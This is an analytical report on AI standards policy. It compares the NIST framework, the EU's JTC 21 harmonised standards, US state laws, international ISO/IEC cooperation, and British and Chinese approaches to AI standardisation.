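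A company could try to map the NIST framework to the European standard by combining two existing tables. Microsoft's crosswalk maps the NIST framework to ISO/IEC 42001, and a table in the October 2025 draft of EN 18286 maps ISO/IEC 42001 to the European text. But each match shows only that two passages deal with the same subject. The hiring company's bias test matches the NIST subcategory on fairness and would match a European clause on testing, yet it failed the European criterion. Combining the tables makes this problem worse because it relies on ISO/IEC 42001, which the Commission did not accept as a substitute.

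NIST warns that listing a crosswalk does not imply that NIST endorses it or that the two documents fully cover each other. A crosswalk is useful for finding documents that a company already has, but an auditor has to read them to judge whether they are good enough.

### The NIST framework also spreads

US states have given the NIST framework some of the legal weight it lacks in federal law. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile.

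Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, gave companies a defence if they found and corrected a violation and otherwise followed the latest version of the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. It also used these texts to measure whether a company's risk management was reasonable. Legislators then postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while industry and the governor pressed for a rewrite. The 2024 text shows how a state can use the framework, but it may not be what Colorado requires now.

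These defences are weaker than the presumption of conformity because the burden of proof stays with the company. In Texas, the company has to show that it found the violation itself and followed the profile. Because the reference is to the latest version, NIST's revision could also change what the defence requires without a vote in a state legislature.

Both states also accept other recognised risk management frameworks, although Colorado's text required them to be at least roughly as strict. The Texas clause could in principle cover EN 18228 once it is finished, which would give an American company a reason to use a European standard at home. However, no court appears to have ruled on this, and a cautious lawyer would choose the document that the law names.

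The evidence of the NIST framework's influence abroad is mostly crosswalks, which match its contents to those of other guidance. Government-backed bodies in Singapore, South Korea and Japan have produced or helped to produce crosswalks to their own guidance, the latest in May 2025. They evidently expect companies to want both. But each country kept its own text, so the crosswalks show that the framework has become a common reference point and are little evidence of how many companies follow it. JTC 21 has no comparable set of foreign crosswalks yet, which is unsurprising because the committee's first harmonised standard came out in July 2026.

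### American trade objections

The US government also opposes the European rules directly. On 31 March 2026, the Office of the US Trade Representative sent Congress its annual report on barriers to American exports (USTR, 2026). Like the previous report, it lists the AI Act as a trade barrier, according to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"* (St. Louis, 2026), a critical account by a trade campaigner at the US consumer group Public Citizen.

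Earlier editions of the report also objected to the European standards system. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, their counterpart for telecommunications, can write harmonised standards, so following an American standard gives an exporter's product no presumption of conformity. The complaint describes the system accurately, but it has limited force for AI because US companies have people on JTC 21 and the NIST framework was never written as a product standard.

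When President Trump threatened tariffs over foreign digital regulation in August 2025, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems, but it gave delays in Europe as the reason.

The threat probably endangers the spread of the rules more than the rules themselves. A smaller country that depends on American trade may hesitate to copy a law that Washington calls a barrier. So far, though, there is little sign that the report lists countries for copying the law. It names AI policies in five other jurisdictions, and St. Louis says that it mostly targets support for local AI industries, such as subsidies in Japan and procurement rules in South Korea. The US Supreme Court has also ruled the tariffs behind the 2025 campaign illegal, although the administration is looking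 for other legal grounds.

### Free access and outside specifications

NIST's clearest practical advantage is that its framework is free to read. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 5 March 2024 reduced that advantage. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission had refused, citing copyright. The court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them.

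The judgment obliged the Commission to grant access to documents it holds, but did not stop standards bodies from selling them. The same reasoning should cover EN 18286 now that the Commission has listed it, but probably not a draft such as prEN 18228, which has no legal effect. A small software company in Kenya or Brazil that wants to prepare early still has to buy the draft.

According to EUbusiness, the Commission's October 2026 proposal would turn this case law into a general rule, with dedicated repositories where anyone can read the standards free of charge. Free access could increase the standards' influence abroad, since foreign officials can hardly recommend standards they haven't read, nor can foreign companies test them. It would also remove the obstacle to a NIST crosswalk.

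A second part of the proposal could help American texts. The Commission wants to make more use of technical specifications from outside the European standards bodies, under certain conditions, and to let other organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. Provisional documents could support conformity while a full standard is being developed. If the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard, the Commission could fall back on common specifications, which are technical rules it adopts itself. It expects the changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

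The AI RMF is poorly suited to such use because it contains no requirements that a product could be checked against. A standard developed from one of NIST's zero drafts would be more suitable. Politics make the use of outside standards less likely, however, since Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's executive vice-president, presented the proposal as a way for Europe to keep setting rules instead of following standards designed elsewhere. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal, and they may well tighten the conditions for outside specifications.

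## International standards, the United Kingdom and China

A European standard can also reach other countries as an international standard. If ISO or IEC, which write standards for worldwide use, publish a text that began in Europe, a government that would never cite an EU document may cite the international version. So far, AI texts have mostly gone the other way, from the international bodies to Europe.

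JTC 21's international counterpart is ISO/IEC SC 42. The American standards institute, ANSI, runs SC 42's secretariat (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, 2025, title page). More than 250 experts from over 35 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China, attended SC 42's meeting in Singapore in April 2026, according to Indiplomacy (2026). National bodies such as DIN belong to both the European and international systems, and some experts edit texts for both committees.

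### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

CEN and ISO signed the Vienna Agreement in 1991 to avoid duplicating work. Either organisation can adopt a standard the other has finished, or they can develop one text together and vote on it in parallel. ISO leads joint projects by default, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement and the different cooperation modalities* (2026). CEN can lead only if it justifies doing so and wins the support of a simple majority of the ISO committee's participating members from outside CEN. In SC 42, those members include the United States and China.

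The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016 between CENELEC and IEC favours international work even more. CENELEC offers its new projects to IEC first, unless they would not meet European needs, and most IEC drafts automatically go to a parallel European vote. CENELEC also offers IEC all the standards it has developed itself for possible conversion into international ones, according to CENELEC's *IEC - CENELEC Agreement on Common planning of new work and parallel voting* (2016). JTC 21 belongs to both CEN and CENELEC, so both agreements are relevant to its work.

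Countries can choose whether to adopt an IEC standard, but every CENELEC member must adopt a European standard (EN). A text can therefore pass easily in an IEC vote and still fail in a European one.

CEN-CENELEC has published figures on the exchange between CEN and ISO:

| Standards published | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developed jointly by ISO and CEN | 392 | 375 |
| Finished ISO standards adopted by CEN | 80 | 62 |
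| Finished CEN standards adopted by ISO | 11 | 9 |

ISO published 1,497 standards in 2025, and nine of them, or 0.6%, came from CEN. The figures do not show how many texts CEN offered, but they show that Europe shapes ISO's standards almost entirely through joint projects, so a committee that writes a standard alone gives up the usual way of influencing ISO.

### ISO/IEC 42001 has a European edition

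In August 2024, JTC 21 had not yet decided whether it needed to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, according to ETUC's account of its project list. It later adopted the standard even though the Commission would not harmonise it. The Estonian edition took effect on 1 April 2026, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue lists "None" under related directives or regulations (EVS (2026)).

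BSI, the British standards body, confirms in *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) that the European edition has no technical differences from the international one. BSI offers a refund to customers who already own the 2023 version and bought the new one by mistake.

In a July 2026 webinar, BSI (2026) compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. It found that the international standard doesn't address three of the Act's requirements: a strategy for regulatory compliance, the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does cover data management, but through controls that a company can leave out. The certificate alone therefore doesn't show whether a company has done much or little of what Article 17 requires.

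### The logging standard combines both systems

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can later trace what a system did. SC 42, the international committee, is leading joint work with JTC 21 on a standard for these logs, ISO/IEC 24970. It describes the capabilities a logging system needs and a common way to structure the records. Members voted on the draft between November 2025 and February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard had reached its final draft by June, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July.

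ETUC expects the standard to support Article 12 at least in part, if the Commission assesses it positively. JTC 21 is covering the rest in prEN 18229-1, which reached public enquiry in spring 2026. This European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and adds requirements on choosing which events to log, instructions for users, and remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places (VDE). Smith describes the result as an international technical text with a European layer on top that connects it to the law.

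This arrangement is convenient for companies that sell worldwide, because they can build one logging system to the international standard and add the European requirements where they apply. If they do, the part adopted outside Europe will be an ISO/IEC standard, which few users there will connect with JTC 21.

Joint projects also give Europe some influence over standards that other countries use. When CEN wants a joint standard harmonised, the draft that ISO members vote on includes an annex linking it to EU law. Consultants check the draft against that law, and a negative assessment can suspend the final vote for up to 12 weeks. The committees may then revise the text, drop the link to EU law or continue separately. ISO leaves the annex out of the version it publishes, but changes made to satisfy the consultants can remain in the main text.

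European experts also have influence as editors. JTC 21's 2024 project list names an Austrian as editor of the ISO/IEC standard on what information to disclose about an AI system, and a Frenchman as editor of standards on the robustness of neural networks.

### Why JTC 21 wrote two standards alone

In 2024 JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO/IEC, one on risk management (now prEN 18228) and one on trustworthiness (now the prEN 18229 series). The only reason ETUC gives is the "specificities of the European context".

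*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the Commission's in-house scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), argues that existing international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of the organisation using the AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. ISO's general standard on risk management accordingly defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whereas the AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity.

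Suppose a bank's scoring software wrongly refuses one loan applicant in 50. The bank loses a little business and might reasonably conclude that the error is too small to be worth fixing, but the harm is serious for a family that cannot buy a home as a result. A risk process built around the bank's objectives can take account of that harm only if fair treatment is one of those objectives.

The JRC also objected that much of the international work describes how an organisation should behave, while the Act regulates products. Some of the work contains only guidance, which cannot give a presumption of conformity. The JRC still suggested reusing the international work on transparency, parts of ISO/IEC 42001, and existing computer security standards.

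This argument explains why Europe could not simply adopt the existing texts. It is a weaker reason for refusing to write new ones with SC 42, because ISO can write standards that put people first. Its risk management standard for medical devices, ISO 14971, defines risk in terms of harm, and the EU has harmonised the European edition. Fundamental rights are harder to standardise, since countries disagree about them much more than about injuries. Time mattered as well, because JTC 21 was already late and a joint project would have needed the agreement of countries with no interest in the EU's deadline.

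*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) argues that European standards should import or refer to international clauses wherever possible instead of rewriting them, which would spare global companies from conflicting requirements. It also argues that the European text should be precise where EU law has no international equivalent. JTC 21's 2024 list names Piercosma Bisconti as editor of the trustworthiness standard.

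### What the refusal costs

Standards that support EU law often have no international counterpart, and many European product rules have worked without one. According to CEN-CENELEC, 71.5% of the harmonised standards that CEN had offered for listing at the end of March 2026 had no relation to an ISO text.

The lack of a joint standard is still a considerable disadvantage for Europe in risk management. A joint standard would have had an ISO/IEC number and appeared in the catalogues of countries that have no reason to buy a European one. Those countries can already use ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, which Europe has also adopted. A ministry in Brazil or Kenya that wants to recommend a text on AI risk will probably choose the one its own standards body helped to approve.

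JTC 21 could still propose its finished standards to SC 42. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) listed transferring work to ISO as an option for the committee. JTC 21 does not appear to have done this yet with any of the standards it developed itself. When ISO adopts a CEN standard, it expects to make only minimal changes, such as updating references. But prEN 18228 is tied so closely to the AI Act that SC 42 might find it easier to start a new project.

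A joint text might have been adopted more widely but protected people less. Countries with very different views on privacy and discrimination would have had to agree on it, and the easiest way to agree would have been to leave the difficult points vague. The refusal was probably the right decision for companies that must comply with the Act, but it is harder to defend as a way of spreading European standards.

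The burden is smaller for trustworthiness because the part on logging already refers to an international text. The European standards on bias and datasets could also refer to international texts, but their drafts are unfinished.

SC 42 is moving into subjects that the Commission has not yet asked JTC 21 to cover. In April 2026 Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave (Simmons & Simmons' *AI View 30 April 2026* (2026)). SC 42 has also approved a project on evaluating large language models, according to ETUC. If the Commission later requests standards for general-purpose models, companies may already be using an international one.

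### Britain adopts standards for a law it doesn't have

BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC after the United Kingdom left the EU, so it has to publish their standards as British ones. It announced EN 18286 on 24 July 2026 (BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026)) and sells it as BS EN 18286:2026. Members must also withdraw conflicting national standards, so although the British government can write a different AI law, BSI could not support it with standards that conflict with the European ones.

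BSI has less say over these texts than a body such as DIN. It can appoint experts to JTC 21 to help draft them, and it can comment on the drafts. But under a 2022 amendment to the EU's regulation on standards, only national bodies recognised under EU law can take the main decisions on texts requested by the Commission, including whether to adopt them. BSI lost that recognition with Brexit, so it has no formal power to approve these standards, though it must still publish them.

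A European standard (EN) adopted in Britain gives no presumption of conformity there unless the government "designates" it under British product law. The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act, so it has no general duties for high-risk AI that compliance with BS EN 18286 could be presumed to meet. A British company might use the standard to show a customer or a court that it took reasonable care. A British company that sells a high-risk system in the EU gets the same presumption there as a German competitor.

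Britain also tries to influence AI standards by helping people to find and discuss them. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, runs the AI Standards Hub with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. The Hub, launched in 2022, offers training, research, events and a free database of international, European and British standards, but does not write standards itself. The database entry for the logging standard, for example, gives a summary, the stage of development and the organisation responsible, and includes a discussion forum (AI Standards Hub's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*).

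The Hub also works directly with JTC 21. On 22 April 2025 it held an online workshop with the committee's inclusiveness group to inform the European risk management standard, according to ETUC (2025). Workshops like this let British researchers and civil society groups contribute without a vote, although JTC 21 does not have to follow their advice.

### China's standards and the state

In China, government bodies plan AI standards alongside the rules those standards support. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes the standards on AI safety and security and works closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A separate national subcommittee on AI covers more general technical subjects and is China's counterpart to SC 42. In December 2024, the industry ministry set up another AI standards committee for the sectors it oversees.

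The clearest difference from Europe is that China's standard on labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, is mandatory, while EN 18286 is voluntary. The Chinese standard has applied since 1 September 2025 and supports a regulation that the Cyberspace Administration and three other bodies issued in March 2025. Services must add labels that people can see or hear, and put information about the content's origin in the file's metadata. The text of a label on an image, for example, must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side.

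Most Chinese AI standards are voluntary and carry the prefix GB/T instead of GB, but regulators can make them hard to avoid in practice. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services were formally only a technical document, but they set out what a company should test before seeking approval to launch a public chatbot. The company must sample at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. European drafters have avoided such pass marks. Many of the Chinese tests check for politically forbidden content, so a company elsewhere could use the method but is unlikely to want the same questions.

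TC260 also published an AI safety governance framework in September 2024 and revised it a year later. The framework lists risks ranging from poor training data to loss of human control over AI, and matches them with technical and organisational measures. Like the NIST framework, it is not binding. It covers advanced general-purpose models, which JTC 21's standards cover only indirectly.

In 2024 China's industry ministry and three other government bodies set targets for 2026: more than 50 new national and industry standards for AI, over 1,000 companies applying them, and participation in developing at least 20 international standards. The European Commission also directs the work of JTC 21, but it does so by listing the legal requirements that the standards must cover. A target for the number of standards encourages quantity, and meeting it would not show that companies had changed their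 products.

| | Europe (JTC 21) | China |
|---|---|---|
| State direction | The Commission requests standards and reviews them; national bodies vote | Ministries and regulators set plans and oversee the committees |
| Binding force | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity once listed | Some mandatory; most voluntary, though regulators rely on some |
| Main subjects | High-risk systems; harm to health, safety and rights | Generative AI, content, security and industrial uses |
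| Routes abroad | The EU market, CEN and CENELEC membership, ISO and IEC | Chinese exports, agreements with trade partners, ISO and IEC |

China has fewer ways than the EU to make foreign companies follow its AI standards. The main American chatbots are not officially available there, so their makers have no Chinese version to extend to the rest of the world. Chinese standards are more likely to spread through exports of Chinese products, for instance when a government buys a complete surveillance or city-management system. China has also signed standards agreements with many countries in its Belt and Road programme of trade and infrastructure. These agreements make adoption easier, but they do not show that a partner has adopted a particular AI standard, and clear examples of adoption are hard to find.

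China competes with Europe on more equal terms in SC 42. It hosted the committee's first meeting, in Beijing in 2018, and has one vote, like every other participating country. European countries have more votes between them, but each national body votes for itself. Neither side can turn its own law into an international standard without persuading others, who would be hard to persuade on China's content rules or on definitions taken from the AI Act. Both have better prospects with technical subjects such as logging and testing, where a country can accept the text without accepting the politics behind it.
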